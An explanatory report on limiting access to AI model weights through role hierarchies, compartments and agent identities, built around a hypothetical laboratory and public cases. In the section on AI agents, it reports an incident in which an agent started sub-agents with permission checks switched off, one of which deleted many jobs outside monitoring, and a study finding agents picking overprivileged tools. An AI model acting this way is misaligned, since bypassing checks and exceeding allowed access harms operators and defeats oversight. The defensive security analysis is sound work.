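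RAND also treats leaders as a possible source of attacks. Its list of attack methods includes ones that some or all of a company's executives knowingly support, for example in return for payment. At level 4, it recommends that staff know how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, such as to the FBI if a senior official is involved. It also recommends giving the security team enough power to refuse demands from company leaders. At level 5, senior officials and people with access to sensitive material receive physical protection, such as security guards, partly so that nobody can threaten them into cooperating.

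Companies could not reach level 5 when RAND published its report. Experts largely agreed on the measures for levels 1 and 2 but disagreed much more about levels 4 and 5, especially where the measures would slow work or change a company's culture.

### Why know-how is harder to confine

A laboratory also has to protect the methods it uses to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels to these methods, drawing on a workshop with 20 experts.

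A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas can also be explained in a few sentences. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on network traffic would delay the theft of a checkpoint for years, but they would not stop someone from describing a training method.

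A thief can run a model immediately with stolen weights, but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method, which can then be applied to many later models. Someone with the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them, so giving directors access to the weights also gives them some technical details they might not otherwise see.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main protection. At level 2, a company uses role-based access control and an informal rule that teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. At level 3, it divides the research into formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software enforces the boundaries, and staff receive powerful permissions only when they need them. At level 4, each compartment has separate encryption keys. At level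 5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them, or in a closely related set.

In a fictional example, Dr. Chen chooses training data and wants to know how the data affects another team's secret training recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends only a summary of how the results vary with the data. At level 3, a researcher with access to the recipe prepares a version that leaves out its techniques, and the system logs the transfer.

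A compartment's list of authorised people does not depend on rank, so a director in charge of two compartments is not automatically on either list. But a company could undo this by making each compartment a role and placing the Director role above all of them. The director would then inherit access to every compartment, although compartments are meant partly to reduce the number of people with complete knowledge. At level 5, a role like the laboratory's Director would conflict with the rule against working across the most sensitive compartments.

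Keeping know-how from directors is harder than keeping weights from them. A director can supervise a training run without reading its checkpoint, but someone who decides which research to fund has to know which methods work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention executives' memories and presentations to leadership among the places where this knowledge is held. A company that removed weight access from all its leaders would still have to protect their conversations.

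Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers might already use many of the measures at the lower levels. This doesn't establish that any particular company uses them.

### What companies have said publicly

In late 2023, the technology news site VentureBeat reported several companies' statements about weight security. The companies have since grown and changed their security policies, so the statements are useful mainly as a record of what the companies were willing to say at the time.

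Meta committed to restricting access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it. This comes close to the principle of least privilege, but it leaves open who decides what a job requires. If a company defines a research director's job as everything its research staff do, the permissions the director inherits from their roles can appear to satisfy the rule.

OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. Other organisations could use its most capable models only by sending requests to OpenAI's own service. The statement does not specify which employees at either company could read the weights.

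Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half of his working time protecting the file containing the weights of Claude, the company's model. Anthropic then had roughly 300 employees, a count of its whole workforce rather than of the people who could open the file.

None of these statements gives the number of people with access to weights. They also do not specify whether access required a second person's approval, whether permissions expired, or whether executives followed the same rules as engineers.

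### Who counts as an insider

A published count of staff with access to weights would mean little unless the company also explained whom it counted. A dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger security for more capable models, concerned how to define such access. One of the policy's standards promised strong protection against most attackers trying to steal weights, but excluded sophisticated insiders. The disputed wording defined these as insiders who have "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights".

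A critic argued that the term "sophisticated insiders" covered many people outside Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide computing power to Anthropic, and the critic reasoned that the executives who run their data centres have access to the machines that process its models. If all these people counted as sophisticated insiders, the standard would include no promise of protection against them.

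Someone at Anthropic replied that they had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights. They had asked colleagues why the policy used different words, but still did not know. They thought most of the people who fitted the definition worked at Anthropic, but did not give a number.

Under the narrower reading, a data-centre executive without authorised access was not a sophisticated insider, so the standard had to protect the weights from that executive. The critic doubted that it did, because a skilled team with unlimited physical access to a machine can often break into it. Another participant replied that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and that being able to enter a data centre is different from being able to read the data on its machines. The person at Anthropic believed that the company met its standard,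 but said that they did not make that decision and did not know all the details.

The invented laboratory would have a similar problem with its own staff. It could arrive at three different totals:

| Definition of an insider | People in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Can submit jobs to, or administer, the systems that process or store weights | 103 |
| Has W directly or through inheritance | 23 |
| Has a role to which an administrator assigned W directly | 12 |

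The first total combines the 76 people who can submit jobs with the 29 who can administer storage, counting the two directors only once. All three totals could appear in an honest report. The phrase "can request time-limited access" has the advantage of including people who do not have access now but could obtain it, such as a research lead with a dormant role.

### The recording device at OpenAI

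In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whose case provides some evidence about internal access, though not about weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September, and its staff found it about two days later.

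The engineer was not authorized to enter the room or take part in its meetings, but security cameras recorded him near it on several dates. The meetings often covered confidential research, product plans and the company's technical progress. If the allegations are true, he was trying to get information from senior staff that his position did not give him. Restricting executives' access to weights would not have protected these conversations.

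AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) adds that, according to a court filing, the engineer used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He also searched for which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Senior staff were therefore of interest for their travel and meetings as well as their knowledge.

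OpenAI provided the tool for its employees, so the engineer may have had permission to read everything it found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with broad access could also reveal information to people who lack permission to open it themselves. A laboratory can avoid this by having the tool check each user's permissions before it retrieves a document.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers responded to the case by calling for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Tighter digital permissions would have made the alleged searches harder, but the recorder was a failure of physical security.

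### Earlier warnings from OpenAI staff

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that some employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to AsiaOne, some of those employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

One concern was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

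OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. One of the five sources also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another person familiar with the matter said that in August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure.

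The staff accounts are anonymous, and people who raised complaints may remember the company's response unfavourably. But OpenAI did not dispute that it has a large shared repository, and it confirmed in its reply that it treats weights differently from ordinary code. It did not say how many people can read the weights or how many of those people are senior staff.

### Whether inheritance has caused excess access

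The staff warnings describe overly broad access, which came from putting many projects in one place. An engineer and a director with access to the shared repository could both see its contents without either inheriting access from the other. The criminal case does not involve inherited roles either. Neither the warnings nor the case shows that a role hierarchy gave senior staff at OpenAI unnecessary access to weights.

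The statements from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe how permissions pass between roles. The claim that a particular AI developer has given its leads or directors excess weight access through inheritance is therefore an inference from how role-based systems work and from audits that found other kinds of excess access at government agencies. A developer that had moved weight access to private roles, or had never linked its access roles to its management chart, would not have this problem.

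A developer could publish both the number of people it assigned directly to roles with permission to access the weights and the total number authorised for those roles, including by inheritance. Outsiders could then subtract the first from the second to find how many people had access only through inheritance, and the developer would not have to name them or reveal where it keeps its weights.

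## A role hierarchy for research, infrastructure and security staff

The invented laboratory's two figures for raw weight access (W) are 12 people assigned directly and 23 authorized in total. The design below is a proposal for reducing the total to 12. It does not describe any real company, and a laboratory that divides its work differently would need different roles.

### Permissions that each job needs

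The proposal is based on tasks instead of the management chart, and a role gets one of the six permissions only if its members need that permission for their own work.

In the research branch, researchers need to query the model (I) and submit jobs (J). Research leads need only I and J to plan experiments and judge results, but they also use the pretraining engineers' dashboards. Pretraining engineers restart failed runs and inspect damaged checkpoints, and the proposal initially assumes that all eight need W for this. To give leads the dashboards without W, it splits the engineers' role in two. Leads inherit from Pretraining Engineer, which keeps the dashboards, and a private role called Checkpoint Debugger holds W.

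In the infrastructure branch, the four storage operators could both administer storage (S) and read its contents. The proposal separates these tasks. An infrastructure engineer copies the encrypted files to the second site, and a member of a private role called Copy Verifier checks that the copy opens. Copy verifiers have W but not S, so they cannot replace a checkpoint with an altered one. Infrastructure managers inherit S because they take turns being on call for storage failures.

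In the security branch, analysts read the access logs (L), and security managers need L to review the analysts' findings. Key custodians control the decryption key (K), including who may use it. They no longer inherit L, so other people check the records of what they do. No role has both K and W, because one way to cut off a person with W is to withdraw their use of the key, and a person who also had K could undo that.

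Directors decide what to fund and when to release a model. They need evaluation results, budgets and incident reports, and may want to try the model themselves. Their role therefore has I and permission to read these documents, and inherits no permissions from the three branches.

### The proposed hierarchy

| Role | Members | Inherits directly from | Permissions assigned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
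| Employee | none directly | – | none of the six |
| Researcher | 60 | Employee | I, J |
| Pretraining Engineer | none at first | Researcher | none of the six |
| Checkpoint Debugger (private) | 8 | Pretraining Engineer | W |
| Research Lead | 6 | Pretraining Engineer | none of the six |
| Infrastructure Engineer | 20 | Employee | S |
| Copy Verifier (private) | 4 | Employee | W |
| Infrastructure Manager | 3 | Infrastructure Engineer | none of the six |
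| Security Analyst | 10 | Employee | L |
| Key Custodian (private) | 3 | Employee | K |
| Security Manager | 2 | Security Analyst | none of the six |
| Director | 2 | Employee | I |

The proposal has one more role than the original but the same total of 19 entries, made up of 8 permission assignments and 11 links. Every role except Employee has exactly one immediate descendant, so the design also works in a product that supports only limited hierarchies.

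Two separation-of-duty constraints protect it from later mistakes by forbidding anyone to belong to two roles in the same set:

({Infrastructure Engineer, Checkpoint Debugger, Copy Verifier, Security Analyst, Key Custodian}, 2)

({Researcher, Infrastructure Engineer}, 2)

The first prevents anyone from combining S, W, L and K through these roles. The second keeps J and S apart, because someone with both could replace the model with an altered version. The laboratory also forbids any role above the three private ones and allows only two roles to hold W.

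The following table compares people's access by job. The pretraining engineers become checkpoint debuggers, and the storage operators become copy verifiers.

| Original job | People | Permissions before | Permissions after | People with W before | People with W after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 60 | I, J | I, J | 0 | 0 |
| Pretraining engineer | 8 | I, J, W | I, J, W | 8 | 8 |
| Research lead | 6 | I, J, W | I, J | 6 | 0 |
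| Infrastructure engineer | 20 | S | S | 0 | 0 |
| Storage operator | 4 | S, W | W | 4 | 4 |
| Infrastructure manager | 3 | S, W | S | 3 | 0 |
| Security analyst | 10 | L | L | 0 | 0 |
| Key custodian | 3 | L, K | K | 0 | 0 |
| Security manager | 2 | L, K | L | 0 | 0 |
| Director | 2 | I, J, W, S, L, K | I | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **118** | | | **23** | **12** |

The number of people with S falls from 29 to 23, and the number with K from 7 to 3. Nobody has both.

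Editing the original hierarchy into this shape would be risky, because some products keep implied links after a deletion. If the laboratory deleted Director's three links in such a product, Director would still inherit S from Infrastructure Engineer and K from Key Custodian. It is safer to create new roles, move people into them and then delete the old ones.

### A lead who needs W for two weeks

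Suppose Tomas, a research lead, suspects that the software for saving checkpoints is damaging some layers, and he needs two weeks with the files to find out. He submits a request with the name of the checkpoint, the reason and an end date. A checkpoint debugger confirms that Tomas can't find out through the job service, and a security manager approves the request. An administrator then assigns him by name to the Checkpoint Debugger role, so 13 people have W for those two weeks.

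The administrator should not link Research Lead to Checkpoint Debugger instead, because all six leads would gain W and the total would rise to 18. If the leads together need W three times a year, for two weeks each time, temporary assignments would give them six person-weeks of access a year, compared with 312 if all six had permanent access.

User assignments in ANSI's model have no end dates, so unless the product adds them, the laboratory needs a scheduled program to remove Tomas from the role. ANSI's standard also doesn't specify what happens if he is using the role when he is removed. A product may end his session, switch off the role within it, or wait for him to log out. The laboratory should choose a product that does one of the first two, since a session can stay open for days.

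Tomas should work on an isolated machine that cannot send files elsewhere, because removing him from the role would not delete a copy of the weights he had already made.

### A promoted pretraining engineer

When the laboratory promotes Ines to research lead, an administrator removes her from Checkpoint Debugger and assigns her to Research Lead. She keeps I, J and the dashboards but loses W. Eleven people then have W until someone takes over her old job. If she still has an investigation to finish, she can request temporary access, as Tomas did.

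The administrator might forget to remove Ines from her old role. A rule against holding both Checkpoint Debugger and Research Lead would prevent this by blocking her promotion until she had left the old role, but it would also block Tomas's temporary assignment. The proposal instead makes every assignment to a role with W expire after 90 days unless a security manager renews it. Ines would then keep W for at most 90 days after her promotion, provided that the security manager checks her current job before renewing.

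### A new director over two branches

Suppose the laboratory hires a third director, Amara, to run research and infrastructure. Copying the management chart would place her role above Research Lead and Infrastructure Manager. In the original hierarchy, this role would inherit I, J, W and S, and she would be the 24th person with W. In the proposed hierarchy, it would inherit I, J and S. That is still too much, and the constraint between Researcher and Infrastructure Engineer forbids it.

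An administrator assigns her to Director instead. She can query the model and read reports from both branches, and the number of people with W stays at 12. If she suspects a checkpoint is damaged, she can ask a lead to have someone investigate. The laboratory can separately let directors stop a training run, which requires none of the six permissions.

The second branch does not change her permissions. If the laboratory later gives her responsibility for security as well, she needs another set of reports but no new access to the checkpoint.

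### From 12 people to 7

So far, the proposal has assumed that all eight pretraining engineers need to open checkpoint files. Suppose five of them only restart failed runs. The job service could do this for them by loading the last good checkpoint without showing it to anyone. The laboratory can then move these five from Checkpoint Debugger to Pretraining Engineer, where they keep J but lose W:

3 checkpoint debuggers + 4 copy verifiers = 7 people with W

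This reduction comes from changing the engineers' tasks, not from the hierarchy. The laboratory could have moved the same five engineers to Researcher in the original hierarchy, and the total would also have fallen by five:

| | All eight engineers have W | Three engineers have W |
|---|---|---|
| Original hierarchy | 23 | 18 |
| Proposed hierarchy | 12 | 7 |

At the 1% yearly risk per account assumed earlier, the chance of losing at least one account with W falls from about 11% to 7%.

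Changing tasks takes more work than changing roles, because someone has to build a restart function that engineers trust. Three debuggers may also be too few. The copy verifiers keep W because the second copy is for emergencies, when the laboratory's main systems, including the job service, may have failed.

### Administrators and key custodians

Someone has to administer the roles, and that person can usually obtain W. Suppose four of the infrastructure engineers administer the access system. Any of them could take the Checkpoint Debugger role, so 16 people could get W, or 11 after the change in tasks. The constraints would block the assignment, but an administrator could delete the relevant one first.

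The laboratory should therefore require a second person to approve any change to the constraints or to a role with W or K. Anthropic's 2025 report on its security measures lists two-party authorization among its protections against non-state thieves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on a later company report, lists two-party approval for weight access among ten controls. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applies two-party approval.

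The second person should be someone from outside the administrator's infrastructure team, such as a security manager. ANSI advises organisations to split sensitive work between people with different skills or divergent interests, because they are less likely to collude.

Any of the three key custodians could add themselves to the list of people who may use the key, but they would still need the encrypted files from one of the 23 people with S. So 3 × 23 = 69 pairs of people could decrypt the weights. If the laboratory requires two custodians to approve every change to the list, decrypting the weights this way takes three people.

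The job service is another route to the weights, because it reads them on behalf of 74 people. An engineer who can change its code could make it return the weights. Changes to this code therefore also need a second person's approval, especially when more engineers depend on the service.

### Pressure from senior staff

Leads and directors no longer have W, but they can still put pressure on people who do. The proposal requires a security analyst to approve any copy of the weights outside the usual locations, so a lead has to persuade both an engineer and an analyst in another branch. If each had an independent 10% chance of giving in, the first attempt would succeed 1% of the time instead of 10%.

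The chances are not independent if a director can dismiss both people, so requests from directors need an approver who answers to the board. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends AI companies protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's own protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders, and it believes no frontier developer can yet stop them.

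### AI agents that run under a person's account

These totals count people, but ANSI's concept of a user can extend to autonomous agents. An AI developer needs this extension if its staff use AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.

An agent that runs under a person's account has all of that person's permissions. In the original hierarchy, Tomas's agent could read the checkpoint, and a director's agent would have all six permissions. The proposal removes W from Tomas and the director, so their agents lose it too. But if each of the eight checkpoint debuggers ran ten agents under their own account, 80 agents would have W while the official total remained 12 people. The access logs would record everything the agents did under the debuggers' names.

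Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the access they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough. An agent with W might similarly copy a checkpoint to a temporary folder when it could have submitted a job.

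*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a similar accident. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring did not cover these agents, so it found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The report's commentary does not link the incident to weights, but if an agent had copied a file instead of deleting jobs, the company might not have noticed.

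Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

Current guidance favours giving each AI agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that every agent have its own cryptographic keys. It lists "unintended role inheritance" among the causes of excess access. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* recommends separate credentials and permissions for agents, tied to the person or system that operates them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that agents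 should not impersonate users and should act only when a user has delegated a task to them.

The laboratory could add a thirteenth role, Research Agent, with I and J but not W. An agent in this role should also never have more access than the person it works for. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) combines these limits as an intersection:

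agent's permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent role's permissions ∩ permissions for the task

Suppose Ines, while she is still a checkpoint debugger, asks an agent to restart a failed run. She has I, J and W, the agent's role has I and J, and the task needs only J. The agent gets J:

{I, J, W} ∩ {I, J} ∩ {J} = {J}

The formula also protects against the confused deputy problem, in which someone with less access tricks a trusted program into misusing its access. Even if the laboratory created an agent role with W, an agent in that role could not fetch the checkpoint for a researcher, because the researcher lacks W and the intersection would therefore lack it too.

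The delegation should expire when the task ends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a token that names the person, the task, the permitted tools, the places the agent may send data, a budget and an expiry time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving any sub-agent only the access its part of the task requires, instead of all the first agent's access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges.

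Separate identities create a new problem for separation-of-duty constraints. If Ines has W and her agent has K, a system that treats them as two users will find no violation, even though she controls both. The laboratory has to check the combined permissions of each person and all the agents that act for them.

Asking people to approve every action is a poor substitute for these limits. NIST warns that users who get frequent requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. Ines might reasonably approve an unusually large job, but she should not be able to approve W for an agent.

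The Australian guidance goes further, recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An AI developer is unlikely to follow this throughout its research, but it can for W. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI models with authorized access as potential insider threats, because a model could misuse that access deliberately or by mistake. The paper is about government agencies, where most insider-threat rules refer only to people. A laboratory that audits only its staff would have the same gap.

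More detailed standards are still in development. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues NIST's series. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still seeking comments on a related project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, according to the project page.

### Delay, upkeep and thin cover

The proposal slows some urgent work. A lead who could previously open a damaged checkpoint immediately now has to wake a debugger or wait for approval. If a training run costs $78 million, the reported figure for GPT-4, and lasts 90 days, each idle hour costs about $36,000. The laboratory can shorten the wait by keeping an approver on call, but that person has to work nights too.

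Three debuggers also provide less cover than eight, and each is on call one week in three instead of one in eight. If each person is away one day in ten, as assumed earlier, all three will be away one day in 1,000. Cover is harder to maintain for key custodians if two of them have to approve each change. With three custodians, fewer than two are available on about one day in 36. Adding a fourth would reduce this to one day in 270, but four people would then have K.

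The roles need little upkeep, but the approvals need more. Renewing access every 90 days requires about 48 decisions a year for 12 people, or 28 for seven. Someone also has to maintain the agents' identities and remove those no longer in use.

These costs are probably lower for weights than for research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, at the highest security levels, protecting methods will conflict with productivity more than protecting weights will, because methods are harder to confine. Most of the laboratory's 118 staff would notice no change in their daily work.

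*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging limits on agents by wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. The laboratory can apply the same measures to limits on its staff. If failed runs often wait for a debugger, it should assign a fourth person to that role by name, which would bring the number of people with W to eight. Linking Research Lead to the role would bring the number to 13.
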